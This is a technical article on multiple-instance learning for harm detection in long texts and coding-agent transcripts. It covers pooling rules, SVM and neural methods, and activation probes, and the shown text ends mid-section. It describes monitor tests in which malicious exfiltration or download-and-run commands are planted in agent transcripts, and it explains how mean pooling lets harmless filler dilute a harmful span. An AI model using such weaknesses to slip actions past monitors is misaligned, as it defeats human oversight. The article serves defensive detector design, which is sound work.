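# Multiple-instance learning for detecting harm in long documents and transcripts

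## Treating a document as a bag of spans

Multiple-instance learning trains a classifier using labels for whole collections of items, but not for the individual items. Each collection is called a *bag*, and each item in it is an *instance*. A long document fits this scheme when someone has labeled the whole document without marking which part the label is based on.

Transcripts of coding agents, language models that edit files and run commands for a developer, are a good example. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger note that these transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). For one test, they took the transcript of a harmless session and added a malicious command to one of the agent's actions. The command either sent the user's data to an outside web address or downloaded a script and ran it. A monitoring model then had to give one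 true-or-false answer for the whole transcript. Training a new classifier on answers of this kind means labeling half a million tokens "harmful" when perhaps fifty of them are harmful.

Long transcripts are common. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The sessions include 2 million tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or running a command). *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) uses a smaller release of the same collection, with 5,851 sessions and 2,692,480 turns, or about 460 turns a session.

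Labels tend to exist for the whole document or transcript because people can act on it without pointing to a particular sentence, as when a user reports a conversation, a platform bans an account or an editor rejects an article. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Instance Learning for Offensive Language Detection*, call such records "natural labels". Platforms already hold many of them, whereas sentence-by-sentence annotation is expensive. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, nevertheless labelled agent transcripts chunk by chunk. One language model split each transcript into distinct requests, actions and explanations. A judge model then applied a fixed graph of policy questions to each chunk, using several calls per chunk, and left the chunk unlabelled if the possible answers led to different outcomes. The training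 set contained more than a million labelled chunks.

### Molecules and their shapes

The problem got its name in drug design. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, explain it through a locksmith who wants to know what shape of key opens a supply room. Each staff member hands over a key chain that includes a working key but won't say which key it is. A molecule is like a key chain because it can take on many shapes by rotating some of its bonds. A drug works by fitting into a pocket on a much larger molecule. If any of its shapes fits, the molecule binds and the chemist records it as active, without learning which shape fit. An inactive molecule is more informative, since none of its shapes can fit.

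Dietterich and colleagues tested several algorithms on molecules that human judges had rated as smelling of musk or not. The larger of their two data sets had 39 musks and 63 similar non-musks, with 6,598 shapes in total, or about 65 per molecule. They described each shape by 166 numbers, mostly distances from a point inside the molecule to its surface. Their best algorithm looked for upper and lower bounds on these numbers, which together define a box in many dimensions. It started from a single shape, grew the box to include at least one shape of every musk, selected the bounds that kept out the shapes of the non-musks, and then widened them, which proved necessary for good performance. It classified 89.2% of molecules held out of training correctly. A standard decision-tree program that treated every shape of a musk as a musk got 58.8% right, less than the 61.8% it would have scored by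 always answering "not a musk".

The decision tree recognised 32 of the 39 musks but also classified 35 of the 63 other molecules as musks, a mistake that the box algorithm made twice. This is probably because most shapes of a musk have nothing to do with its smell, and a classifier that learns all of them as positive examples will find a similar one among the dozens of shapes of an odourless molecule. Part of the gap between the two methods arises because boxes suit the chemistry. A plain box around every shape of every musk scored 72.6%, even though, like the tree, it treats them all as positive examples.

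Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) soon applied multiple-instance learning to other problems, including recognising a person in a series of images and selecting stocks. Levien (2026), in *EM-Based Iterations for Multiple Instance Learning on a Query-Value Model*, lists immunology among the method's current uses. A person's antibody sequences form the bag, and only a small fraction of them are relevant to immunity to a given disease.

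Text fits multiple-instance learning less neatly than molecules do, because the spans of a document come in an order and the shapes of a molecule do not. The neural-network formulation in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) assumes that the instances in a bag have no order and do not depend on each other. A detector that treats the turns of a conversation as such a bag gives the same result even if the turns are shuffled.

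### The standard assumption

Call the spans of a document x₁ to x_K, where K can differ from one document to the next. Let y_k be 1 if span k is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. These span labels exist in principle, but nobody has recorded them. The *standard assumption* ties them to the label Y of the document:

Y = max(y₁, y₂, …, y_K)

The document's label Y is 1 if at least one span is harmful and 0 if none is. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) gives a medical example in which one malignant cell indicates cancer, however many healthy cells surround it.

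Raff and Holt stress that the two labels are not interchangeable. In an ordinary classification task, such as telling cats from dogs, swapping the class names doesn't change the problem. Under the standard assumption, a label of 0 means that all K spans are harmless. A label of 1 means only that at least one span is harmful, which leaves 2^K − 1 possible combinations of span labels, or 1,023 for a conversation of ten turns. Harmless documents are therefore more informative about their spans, provided that their labels are right. This is a serious concern with labels from user reports, since a conversation that nobody reported may still contain abuse.

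A harmful span that makes its document harmful is called a *witness*. Raff and Holt trace the term to an early algorithm that judged a bag by its highest-scoring instance. The *witness rate* is the share of spans in a harmful document that are themselves harmful. For example, one harmful turn in a 500-turn transcript gives a witness rate of 0.2%.

The witness rate depends on how the document is divided into spans. Suppose a dangerous command takes up 50 tokens of a 500,000-token transcript. If the spans are windows of 1,000 tokens, one window in 500 holds the command and the rate is 0.2%. If the spans are single tokens, the rate drops to 0.01%. The rate also varies widely between data sets. In the test set of Alfano and colleagues, 2,828 transcripts with harmful content have 26,121 harmful chunks, about nine each, and the average transcript has only twenty labelled chunks. If harmful and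 harmless transcripts have similar numbers of chunks, the witness rate is close to one half. Good results at such a rate are weak evidence of how a method will perform on a long session with one bad command.

### Choices in building a detector

Anyone building a detector this way has to decide what counts as a span, whether to score the spans separately or merge them first, and how to pool the results.

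Technical limits often determine the size of a span. The detector in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) accepts only 512 tokens at a time. Some conversations are longer than that, so one of its two strategies is to process each turn separately. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) allows 8,192 tokens per turn and 64 turns per conversation. The choice of span also affects which alarms count as correct. Alfano and colleagues let a chunk include both a harmful command and the reasoning that leads up to it, so an alarm during the reasoning counts as a success. If they had labelled only the command, that alarm would have counted as an error.

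Probes make it practical to use spans as small as a token. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a language model's *activations* as input, the vectors of numbers that the model computes for each token as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that the monitored model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. Having a second, equally capable language model check every conversation could double the computation. The probe of Alfano and colleagues has about 350,000 trainable parameters and produces a harm score at every token. Since a token's activations also depend on the text before it, even a probe that scores tokens one at a time has some access to context. Kramár and colleagues train their probes with one label per sequence of tokens, as in multiple-instance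 learning.

The next decision is whether to score before or after combining the spans. A *span-level* method scores each span and then combines the scores. A *representation-level* method combines the spans' representations, the vectors that encode their content, into one vector for the document and classifies that. The turn-by-turn strategy in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection* is span-level because it flags a conversation if the detector classifies any turn as malicious. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* uses a representation-level method that averages the turn vectors with learned weights and classifies the result with a small neural network.

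Scoring spans before pooling them can give a different verdict from pooling them first. Suppose each turn's representation has two entries, one for naming a target and one for attack code, and only the combination is harmful. One turn has the values (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Neither is harmful alone, so a span-level method passes both. A representation-level method that takes the entry-by-entry maximum gets (1, 1) and flags the conversation, which is a false alarm if the turns are unrelated. With a linear scoring function and plain averaging, the order makes no difference, because the average of the scores equals the score of the average.

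Ilse and colleagues cite earlier work that favours merging the spans before scoring when the aim is to classify bags. A span classifier trained without span labels may be poor, and its errors carry over into the verdict on the bag. The advantage of scoring spans first is that the scores show which spans led to the verdict.

The last decision is the *pooling rule*, the function that combines many scores or representations into one result. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) considers several for probes, including the maximum, the mean, the score of the last token, and the highest average over any run of neighbouring tokens. Their results can differ greatly when harmful spans are rare. For example, one 500-turn transcript might contain a single harmful turn that scores 0.99 and 499 turns that score 0.02, while another contains 500 turns that all score 0.02. The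 maximum is 0.99 for the first transcript and 0.02 for the second, but the means are about 0.022 and 0.020.

| Pooling rule | Result with the harmful turn | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Max (the highest score) | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Top-k with k = 5 (the average of the five highest) | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Highest average over 10 neighbouring turns | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Mean (the average of all scores) | 0.022 | 0.020 |

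Averaging the scores of all turns nearly hides a single harmful one, an effect known as *dilution*. Ilse and colleagues consider the mean a bad way to combine instance scores, although it can work for combining representations. Max pooling preserves the signal, but one mistaken score of 0.99 in a harmless transcript has the same effect as a correct 0.99 for a harmful turn.

### Measuring errors

The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless documents that a detector flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of harmful ones that it misses. In the musk experiment, which classified molecules instead of documents, the box algorithm had a false positive rate of 3% (2 of 63) and a false negative rate of 23% (9 of 39). The decision tree's rates were 56% and 18%. Most detectors output a number, and the operator chooses the threshold above which to raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold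 reduces the number of harmful documents missed but increases the number of harmless ones flagged.

The *AUC* (area under the curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It can mislead an operator who can tolerate few false alarms. On isolated cybersecurity requests, Alfano and colleagues' probe had a higher AUC (0.962) than any of the three language-model classifiers they compared it with, but all three classifiers did better at false positive rates below 10%.

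It also matters whether a rate is computed over spans or documents. Alfano and colleagues set thresholds so that their probe would flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts in a validation set. On the test set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of harmless transcripts. The first rate is computed over spans and the second over documents, so they do not describe the same decision.

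### Four views of the verdict

Researchers disagree about how to judge a document from its spans. Some follow the standard assumption that one harmful span makes the document harmful, so the highest span score should decide the verdict. Others think the model should learn which spans count, usually through attention pooling, a weighted average in which a trained network sets the weights. The threshold assumption is stricter and holds that several spans must be harmful. For instance, *Safe responses matter* (2026) treats a model's output as harmful when enough of its tokens carry harmful signals. Still others argue that a detector must read a transcript as a whole, because turns that are harmless individually can be harmful in a particular order or combination.

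These views differ on what should happen to the verdict as a document grows from ten spans to ten thousand, and on whether harmless text may cancel a harmful span. They also differ on whether the spans a detector highlights explain its verdict, and on how much a classifier can learn about spans from document-level labels.

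## The view that one harmful span is enough

Max pooling puts the standard assumption into practice. If p₁ to p_K are the estimated probabilities that each span is harmful, the document's score is

P = max(p₁, p₂, …, p_K)

Many content rules have this form. A ban on instructions for making a biological weapon covers any conversation that contains such instructions, however much harmless text surrounds them. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained detectors for requests of this kind on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, which language models generated from a "constitution" of permitted and restricted content categories. Topic labels work similarly. Andrews, Tsochantaridis and Hofmann point out in *Support Vector Machines for Multiple-Instance Learning* that a document with one relevant passage usually counts as relevant.

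Max pooling also shows which span determined the overall score. If turn 212 of a 500-turn conversation has the highest score, a reviewer can open the conversation there and check whether the detector was right.

Adding a span can't lower the maximum score, so an attacker can't hide a malicious command behind pages of harmless text, as long as the extra text doesn't change the command's own score. Raff and Holt cite attacks that got past commercial antivirus software by adding inconsequential content. The same property is convenient for live monitoring, because the detector only has to store the highest score so far. Once that score crosses the threshold, nothing later in the conversation can cancel the alarm.

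The price is that one mistaken score also decides the verdict, and long documents offer more chances for a mistake.

### Support vector machines that look for a witness

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes of points with a boundary that leaves the widest possible margin on either side. It needs a label for every point, but here the points are spans and only the documents are labeled. In the early 2000s, Andrews and colleagues proposed two methods that alternate between guessing the missing span labels and fitting the boundary.

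Their mi-SVM works as follows:

1. Label every span of a harmful document as harmful, and every span of a harmless document as harmless.
2. Train an SVM on these labels.
3. Relabel each span of the harmful documents according to the side of the boundary on which it falls.
4. If this leaves a harmful document with no harmful span, label its highest-scoring span as harmful.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the labels stop changing.

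Step 4 enforces the standard assumption. The spans of harmless documents keep their labels throughout, because those labels were never in doubt.

The other method, MI-SVM, picks a single witness for each harmful document. It first averages the document's spans and trains an SVM to separate these averages from the spans of harmless documents. It then replaces each average with the document's highest-scoring span, and keeps retraining and reselecting until the choices stop changing. The other spans of a harmful document do not affect the boundary. Andrews and colleagues recommend MI-SVM for classifying new documents and mi-SVM for classifying spans accurately.

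They also said they were the first to apply multiple-instance learning to text categorisation. They cut medical article records into overlapping passages of at most 50 words and predicted the subject headings that indexers had assigned to each record. With a linear boundary, mi-SVM classified 67.5% to 93.6% of documents correctly across seven subject headings, and MI-SVM classified 60.2% to 93.9% correctly. Neither method was clearly better. On the larger musk data set, mi-SVM and MI-SVM scored 83.6% and 84.3%, below the 89.2% scored by the box algorithm that Dietterich and colleagues had designed for that task.

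Both methods can stop at a poor solution. Ten harmful documents of ten spans each allow about 10³⁰ combinations of span labels, so neither method searches them all. Each improves its current guess until it can't find a better one nearby. Andrews and colleagues found signs that the methods were getting stuck when they changed how many labels they updated in each round.

### From support vectors to neural networks

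A neural network can learn the span scores together with the features used to compute them. In *Revisiting Multiple Instance Neural Networks*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2016) called the traditional design *mi-Net* and traced it to two earlier networks. Ramon and De Raedt's network used a smooth approximation of the maximum, and Zhang and Zhou's used the maximum itself.

In mi-Net, every span passes through the same small network. The version that Wang and colleagues tested has four layers with 256, 128, 64 and 1 units, and the last unit outputs the span's probability p_i. A pooling layer combines these probabilities into the document's probability, P. Training compares P with the document's label using a penalty, or *loss*, of −log P for a harmful document and −log(1 − P) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake is penalized far more than a hesitant one. Backpropagation computes how a small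 change in each weight would affect the loss, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Because all spans share the same weights, an update based on one span also affects the scores of the others.

Wang and colleagues preferred their own representation-level design, MI-Net, which classified bags more accurately in most of their tests. Raff and Holt object that its final layer can treat the absence of some harmless item as a sign of harm, which violates the standard assumption. They conclude that mi-SVM, MI-SVM and mi-Net all satisfy it.

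### Noisy-or and log-sum-exp

Taking the maximum ignores every span but one. *Noisy-or* combines them all by treating each p_i as the chance that span i is harmful and each span as independent of the rest. The chance that all of them are harmless is then the product of the (1 − p_i), and the chance that at least one is harmful is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K)

*Log-sum-exp* stays closer to the maximum. It raises e to the power of each score times a constant r, averages the results, and converts the average back to the original scale:

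P = (1/r) · log[(exp(r·p₁) + … + exp(r·p_K)) / K]

The exponential inflates high scores far more than low ones. The result approaches the maximum when r is large and the mean when r is small.

In a hypothetical example, documents A and B have five spans each. The spans of A score 0.05, 0.10, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05, as they might if one turn was a request for malware and the others were small talk. All five spans of B score 0.40.

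| Pooling rule | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Noisy-or | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Log-sum-exp, r = 10 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Log-sum-exp, r = 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.24 | 0.40 |

For A, noisy-or multiplies 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.95 to get 0.073 and returns 0.927. For B, it computes 1 − 0.6⁵, which is 0.922. It therefore scores a document with five spans at 0.4 almost the same as one with a single span at 0.9 and four low-scoring spans. That is correct if the five scores are independent evidence, but neighbouring spans usually concern the same subject, and a detector that is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about the next. Log-sum-exp with r = 10 ranks A well above B, while with r = 1 it ranks B higher, as the mean does.

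Log-sum-exp also lacks the guarantee that extra text can't lower the result, because it divides by K. At r = 10, adding five more spans that each score 0.05 lowers document A's result from 0.74 to 0.67. Noisy-or keeps the guarantee because each new factor is at most 1, so it can't increase the product that is subtracted from 1.

Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested how much the independence assumption hurts accuracy on recorded speech. They trained a network on utterances labeled only with which of 39 speech sounds occurred in each, and it had to locate the sounds itself. With max pooling, the network's error rate on test recordings was 40.7%. With noisy-or it was 91.5%, and most of the output was blank. A conventional system trained on the order of the sounds had an error rate of 14.9%.

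The failure has two causes. The network with noisy-or gave one sound a probability of about 0.02 in every one of an utterance's 130 frames. Since 1 − 0.98¹³⁰ is about 0.93, the utterance already had nearly the right score, and raising the score of any frame would barely have reduced the loss. Noisy-or also penalized false alarms too heavily. The network with max pooling wrongly detected a sound across seven neighbouring frames, at a loss of about 15.5. Noisy-or would have counted these as seven separate mistakes, for a loss of at least 48, so the network trained with it learned to keep its scores low.

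Noisy-or did better than max pooling when Wang, Li and Metze tested only whether a sound was present. In a second experiment, on vehicle noises and warning signals in ten-second clips, the two rules were about equally good at identifying which sounds a clip contained. Max pooling was better at locating them within the clip, even when noisy-or used thresholds tuned on the test data. A noisy-or harm detector could therefore classify documents reasonably well while producing span scores of little use to a reviewer. Both networks could pass information between neighbouring frames, which probably helped max pooling learn whole sounds from only the highest-scoring frame. A detector that scores each span in isolation would not have that help.

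### The single-winner problem in training

The maximum depends only on its largest input. If the top span scores 0.52 and another scores 0.50, a small change in the second has no effect on P, so backpropagation sends a learning signal only through the top span. McFee, Salamon and Bello (2018), in *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection*, note that this problem is worst at the start of training, when the scores are close to random and each update depends on one arbitrary instance. They describe max pooling as "sensitive to initialization, generally unstable, and difficult to deploy". *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) also warns of unstable training and poor generalisation when all the credit is assigned to one instance.

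Suppose an untrained network gives 0.52 to a polite greeting and 0.50 to the malicious command that follows it. The document is labeled "harmful", so training raises the score of the highest-scoring span, the greeting, widening its lead. Harmless documents can correct this mistake, because many of them also begin with greetings, and training lowers the greeting's score whenever it is the highest in one of them. But if the highest-scoring span is something that occurs mostly in harmful documents, such as the formatting of a popular jailbreak template, harmless documents will rarely correct it. The detector will then look accurate until someone makes the same request without the template.

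Max pooling also wastes information from harmless documents. In a harmless 500-turn conversation, every turn is known to be harmless, but each update uses only the highest-scoring one. MI-SVM avoids this particular waste by requiring every span of a harmless document to fall on the harmless side of the boundary.

When harmful spans are rare, averaging weakens the learning signal as well as the score. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) analyses this effect in a detector of false statements by language models. The network computes many features for every token, takes the maximum of each feature over all tokens, and scores the resulting vector. Suppose that each feature is active on a tenth of the tokens, and that the token with a feature's highest value also has the longest activation vector among the tokens where that feature is active. The paper's theorem then implies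 that the gradient, which sets the size and direction of an update, is at least ten times as large with max pooling as with mean pooling. The result concerns a single update on a single document, so it doesn't show that max pooling improves training overall.

Fujikawa and Sato's network also spreads the signal more widely than mi-Net does, because each feature can have a different winning token. But this makes it a representation-level method, so its verdict need not come from any single span.

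Using only the winning span can also save memory. A network normally stores its intermediate results for every span for use in backpropagation. *MIL-BERT* (2026), a method for classifying very long texts, cuts a document into excerpts with a rolling window, and only the winning excerpt affects the gradient. Its "double-pass pooling trick" first finds that excerpt and then computes the gradient from it alone, so the memory needed for training no longer grows with the number of excerpts.

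Most remedies share the learning signal among more spans. McFee and colleagues first replaced the maximum with a weighted average in which each span's weight is proportional to exp(p_i), so every span receives some signal and high-scoring spans count for more. But because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the largest weight can be at most e (about 2.7) times the smallest. In a document of 500 spans, no span can have more than about 0.5% of the total weight, compared with 0.2% under plain averaging. For the 500-turn transcript with one turn at 0.99 and the rest at 0.02, this rule returns 0.025, hardly more than the mean of 0.022.

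Their solution, *auto-pool*, makes the weights proportional to exp(α·p_i) and lets the network learn α. At α = 0 the result is the mean, and as α grows it approaches the maximum. With α = 10, the same transcript scores 0.96. On three sets of sound recordings, McFee and colleagues found that their adaptive rules predicted whole-clip labels better than fixed rules, and nearly matched models trained on labels with exact times. A developer who uses auto-pool doesn't have to decide in advance how rare the harmful spans will be, but the training data must resemble the documents the detector will be used on.

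In *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning*, Gildenblat, Ben-Shaul and colleagues (2020) still selected a single instance from each bag but changed how to choose it. They ran the network several times on each instance, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and measured how much the score varied. They then divided each instance's score by this variation and selected the instance with the highest result, so a high score that varied a lot could lose to a lower, steadier one. They tested this on bags of 100 handwritten digits, in which a positive bag held exactly one 9. Their method tended to beat max, mean and attention pooling with 200 to 300 training bags, but attention pooling was as good or slightly better with 350 to 500. These figures average only the best ten of twenty runs for each method, so they leave out many of the failed runs that an unstable method would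 produce.

### Smoothed maxima for activation probes

Probes can score spans as small as a token, which makes a plain maximum especially prone to false alarms, since a single odd word may trigger one. Harmful instructions usually run over many tokens, so most current probes smooth the scores of neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum. One harmful span is still enough to determine the verdict, but the span is now a short stretch of text.

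*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* introduced the *max of rolling means* to activation probing. If s_t is the probe's score at token t and T is the length of the window, the result is

max over i of (s_i + s_{i+1} + … + s_{i+T−1}) / T

The window in that work was 40 tokens long. The scores are *logits*, which can be any number, and a positive score means that harm is more likely than not. Suppose most tokens score −2 and one stray token scores 8. A plain maximum would pick the stray token, but any 40-token window around it averages only −1.75. A 40-token passage that scores 3 throughout averages 3, so smoothing favours the passage over the stray token.

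Smoothing also brings back some dilution. If the harmful passage were only ten tokens long, its highest-scoring window would average −0.75, and a detector with a threshold of 0 would miss it. Even with the longer passage, a live detector's average would not rise above 0 until the seventeenth harmful token, by which time a short command might be complete. Choosing a window length therefore means guessing how long harmful passages are. Alfano and colleagues also considered averaging the logits over a sliding window of K tokens, with K = 1 giving the unsmoothed probe.

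Cunningham and colleagues use an *exponential moving average* (EMA), which gives recent tokens the most weight:

EMA_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·EMA_{t−1}, with EMA₀ = 0

The document's score is the highest value of EMA_t. With α set to 0.5, the current token has half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth. Here s_t is a probability instead of a logit. If the background is 0.02, one token at 0.99 lifts the average to about 0.5, and four in a row lift it to 0.93. This smooths over far fewer tokens than a 40-token window.

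They introduced the exponential moving average (EMA) because probes that average over the whole input were less accurate on long inputs, due to dilution. The method also avoids the single-winner problem, because they train the probe on the average of each prompt's activations, so every token contributes to learning. They apply the moving average and the maximum only when using the probe. The drawback is that the probe isn't trained to score single tokens, even though the verdict depends on those scores.

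Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the same formula to raw scores without first converting them to probabilities, which weakens the protection against stray tokens. A probability can't exceed 1, so one token can add at most 0.5 to the average, but a single raw score of 12 against a background of −2 lifts the average to 5.

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues proposed two further designs for long inputs. Both start by passing each token's activations through a small neural network, which gives a vector y_j for token j. Their *MultiMax* probe has several *heads*, each with its own learned scoring vector v_h. Each head finds its highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up the results:

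f = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

MultiMax replaces the weighted average in an attention probe with a maximum, which is meant to keep long prompts from diluting the signal of a harmful span. The weighted average was found to raise too many false alarms on long inputs. MultiMax uses the hard maximum when the probe is running, though not always in training. Each head then relies on one token, so there is no smoothing across tokens.

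With more than one head, MultiMax departs slightly from the standard assumption, because the heads' maximums can come from different tokens. Suppose one token scores 3 on the first head and −2 on the second, and another token thousands of words later scores −2 and 3. Each token's scores add up to 1, but MultiMax adds the two maximums and returns 6. Two mildly suspicious tokens can therefore produce a high score even if they are unrelated. Adding a token still can't lower the result, because it can't lower any head's maximum.

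Their *max of rolling means attention probe* returns to windows, with a default length w of ten tokens and ten heads. For each head, the score of the window that ends at token t is

v̄_t = (Σ α_j·v_j) / (Σ α_j), summing over the last w tokens

Here v_j is the head's score for token j and α_j is a learned weight that depends on the token's content. The probe takes the maximum over all windows. The weights are meant to keep filler from diluting a short harmful phrase. In a window with three harmful tokens that score 4 and seven filler tokens that score −1, the plain average is 0.5. If the harmful tokens have ten times the weight of the filler, the window scores about 3.1. Each window's score is divided by the sum of the weights in that window, so text elsewhere in the document can't draw weight away from a harmful phrase.

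A related design, the *SWiM* probe, averages scores over sliding windows. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes this as a weighted average that gives higher-scoring windows more weight. Every window, not just the highest-scoring one, therefore receives some learning signal, much as every span does in auto-pool. The probe comes from the work on *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a production-grade system that combines linear probes with separate classifiers and refuses 0.05% of requests in production traffic.

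## The view that the model should learn which spans count

Max pooling and its smoothed variants mostly fix in advance how much the highest-scoring span counts, while in attention pooling this is learned in training. A small network computes a weight for each span from its content, and the weighted average of the span representations represents the document. In a long conversation about recipes that contains one request for malware, the network should learn to give the request a large weight and the recipes small ones.

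In 2014, Pappas and Popescu-Belis used a linear regression model to learn the weights for sentiment analysis. In 2018, Ilse and colleagues proposed using a two-layer network instead and trained it together with the rest of the classifier. They argued that a fixed pooling rule can't adapt to the task, so the developer has to pick the right one beforehand. They also argued that training through a maximum leads to vanishing gradients, which are learning signals too small to improve the network.

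### Why a weighted average is general enough

Ilse and colleagues treat the spans as unordered, so the document's score has to stay the same when the spans are shuffled. Mathematicians call such a function *symmetric*. According to a theorem that Ilse and colleagues take from Zaheer and colleagues (2017), every symmetric function S of a bag has the form

S = g(f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_K))

Here f turns each span into one or more numbers, and g turns the sum over all spans into a score. In noisy-or, for example, f(x_i) is log(1 − p_i) and g(s) is 1 − exp(s), where s is the sum.

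Attention pooling also has this form. For each span with attention score e, f returns exp(e) and the span's representation multiplied by exp(e). Summing each of these over all spans gives the denominator and numerator of a weighted average. The function g then divides the numerator by the denominator and classifies the result.

With flexible enough networks for f and g, this design can in principle compute any score that ignores the order of the spans. A plain sum is enough for this, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer learned weights. Ilse and colleagues also cite a companion theorem showing that the entry-by-entry maximum can approximate any continuous symmetric function. The case for attention therefore depends on experiments that test how well networks of a practical size learn from a practical number of documents.

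### Computing the weights

Let h_k be the representation of span k, a vector of M numbers. Attention pooling computes

e_k = w · tanh(V h_k)

a_k = exp(e_k) / [exp(e₁) + … + exp(e_K)]

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_K h_K

The matrix V turns h_k into L numbers, and tanh squeezes each into the range from −1 to 1. The vector w combines them into one attention score, e_k. The second line, the *softmax* function, makes all the weights positive and sum to one, so the size of z doesn't depend on the number of spans. A final layer then classifies z. Training adjusts V, w and the rest of the model using only the document's label. Ilse and colleagues tried 64, 128 and 256 for L and found little difference.

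Suppose a document has four spans with attention scores of 0, 0, 0 and 3. Their exponentials are 1, 1, 1 and about 20.1, which add up to 23.1. The last span gets a weight of 20.1/23.1, or about 0.87, and each of the others gets about 0.04. If one entry of the representation is 1 for the last span and 0 for the rest, its pooled value is 0.87. Mean pooling would give 0.25 and max pooling would give 1. Adding 496 more spans with a score of 0 would cut the last span's weight to about 0.04.

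Auto-pool, the adjustable rule of McFee and colleagues, also takes a weighted average, but it derives each span's weight from that span's harm score, so only spans that look harmful can receive large weights. Attention pooling computes the weights separately from the harm scores, so it can also give a large weight to a span that is strong evidence of harmlessness.

Ilse and colleagues worried that tanh is almost a straight line for inputs between −1 and 1, which could leave the network unable to learn complicated distinctions. Their *gated* version adds a second matrix, U:

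e_k = w · [tanh(V h_k) ⊙ sigm(U h_k)]

The sigmoid function, sigm, returns numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Each of the L numbers is therefore scaled down by its own factor, which depends on the span.

Attention also eases the single-winner problem of max pooling. Every span receives a learning signal in proportion to its weight, and training can change the weights. A small increase in e_k moves z towards h_k, the representation of span k, at a rate of a_k(h_k − z). If that move would reduce the loss, training raises e_k. A harmful span can therefore gain weight early in training, when the weights are nearly equal, even if it does not have the highest score. But because the rate is proportional to a_k, a span whose weight has fallen close to zero is unlikely to recover.

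### The experiments of 2018

Ilse and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST-bags, which are bags of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A bag was positive if it held at least one 9, which is easy to confuse with a 4 or a 7. They varied the average bag size from 10 to 100 images and the number of training bags from 50 to 500, and always tested on 1,000 new bags.

Attention did best when there were few training bags. With 50 bags of about 50 images each, plain attention reached an AUC of 0.967. Taking the entry-by-entry maximum of the representations gave 0.872, and taking the maximum of the span scores gave 0.576, not much better than guessing. The gap closed with more bags. With 150 bags of about ten images each, the maximum of the span scores reached 0.960, slightly ahead of plain attention (0.949) and gated attention (0.955). By 500 bags, every neural-network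 method had an AUC of at least 0.98, except the one that averaged span scores.

The next experiments used microscope images of tissue. The breast-cancer set had only 58 images, each cut into 672 square patches, and an image was positive if it contained cancer cells. The colon-cancer set had 100 images with a total of 22,444 marked cell nuclei. Each bag held a patch around every marked nucleus in an image and was positive if at least one nucleus belonged to an epithelial cell, the type in which colon cancer originates.

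| Pooling method | Digits, 50 training bags of about 10 | Digits, 500 training bags of about 10 | Breast cancer | Colon cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max of span scores | 0.553 | 0.986 | 0.612 | 0.914 |
| Mean of span scores | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.719 | 0.866 |
| Max of representations | 0.713 | 0.986 | 0.650 | 0.918 |
| Mean of representations | 0.695 | 0.984 | 0.796 | 0.940 |
| Attention | 0.768 | 0.986 | 0.775 | 0.968 |
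| Gated attention | 0.753 | 0.987 | 0.799 | 0.968 |

*All figures are AUCs.*

On the breast-cancer images, gated attention scored 0.799, far above taking the maximum of the span scores (0.612) but only 0.003 above taking the mean of the representations. That 0.003 difference is negligible given standard errors of 0.020 and 0.012, and plain attention scored below the mean. Gated attention found more of the malignant images than the mean did (73% against 65%), but this is also inconclusive because the standard errors are four to five percentage points. The colon-cancer result is firmer, with a lead of 0.028 over the mean and standard errors of about 0.01.

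On the larger musk data set, which comes with ready-made features, attention classified 85.8% of molecules correctly and gated attention 86.3%. The representation-level network of Wang, Yan and colleagues did about as well, at 85.9%, and the original box algorithm had done better two decades earlier, at 89.2%. The 2018 experiments support using attention to train a feature extractor from few labelled bags, but they give much weaker evidence that attention beats averaging representations once the features are good.

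### Attention probes

This distinction matters for language models, whose activations are good features before anyone trains a detector. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues tested an *attention probe*, a design that they credit to Kantamneni and colleagues (2025). If x_t is the vector of activations at token t, the probe computes

a_t = exp(q · x_t) / [exp(q · x₁) + … + exp(q · x_S)]

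f = a₁(v · x₁) + a₂(v · x₂) + … + a_S(v · x_S)

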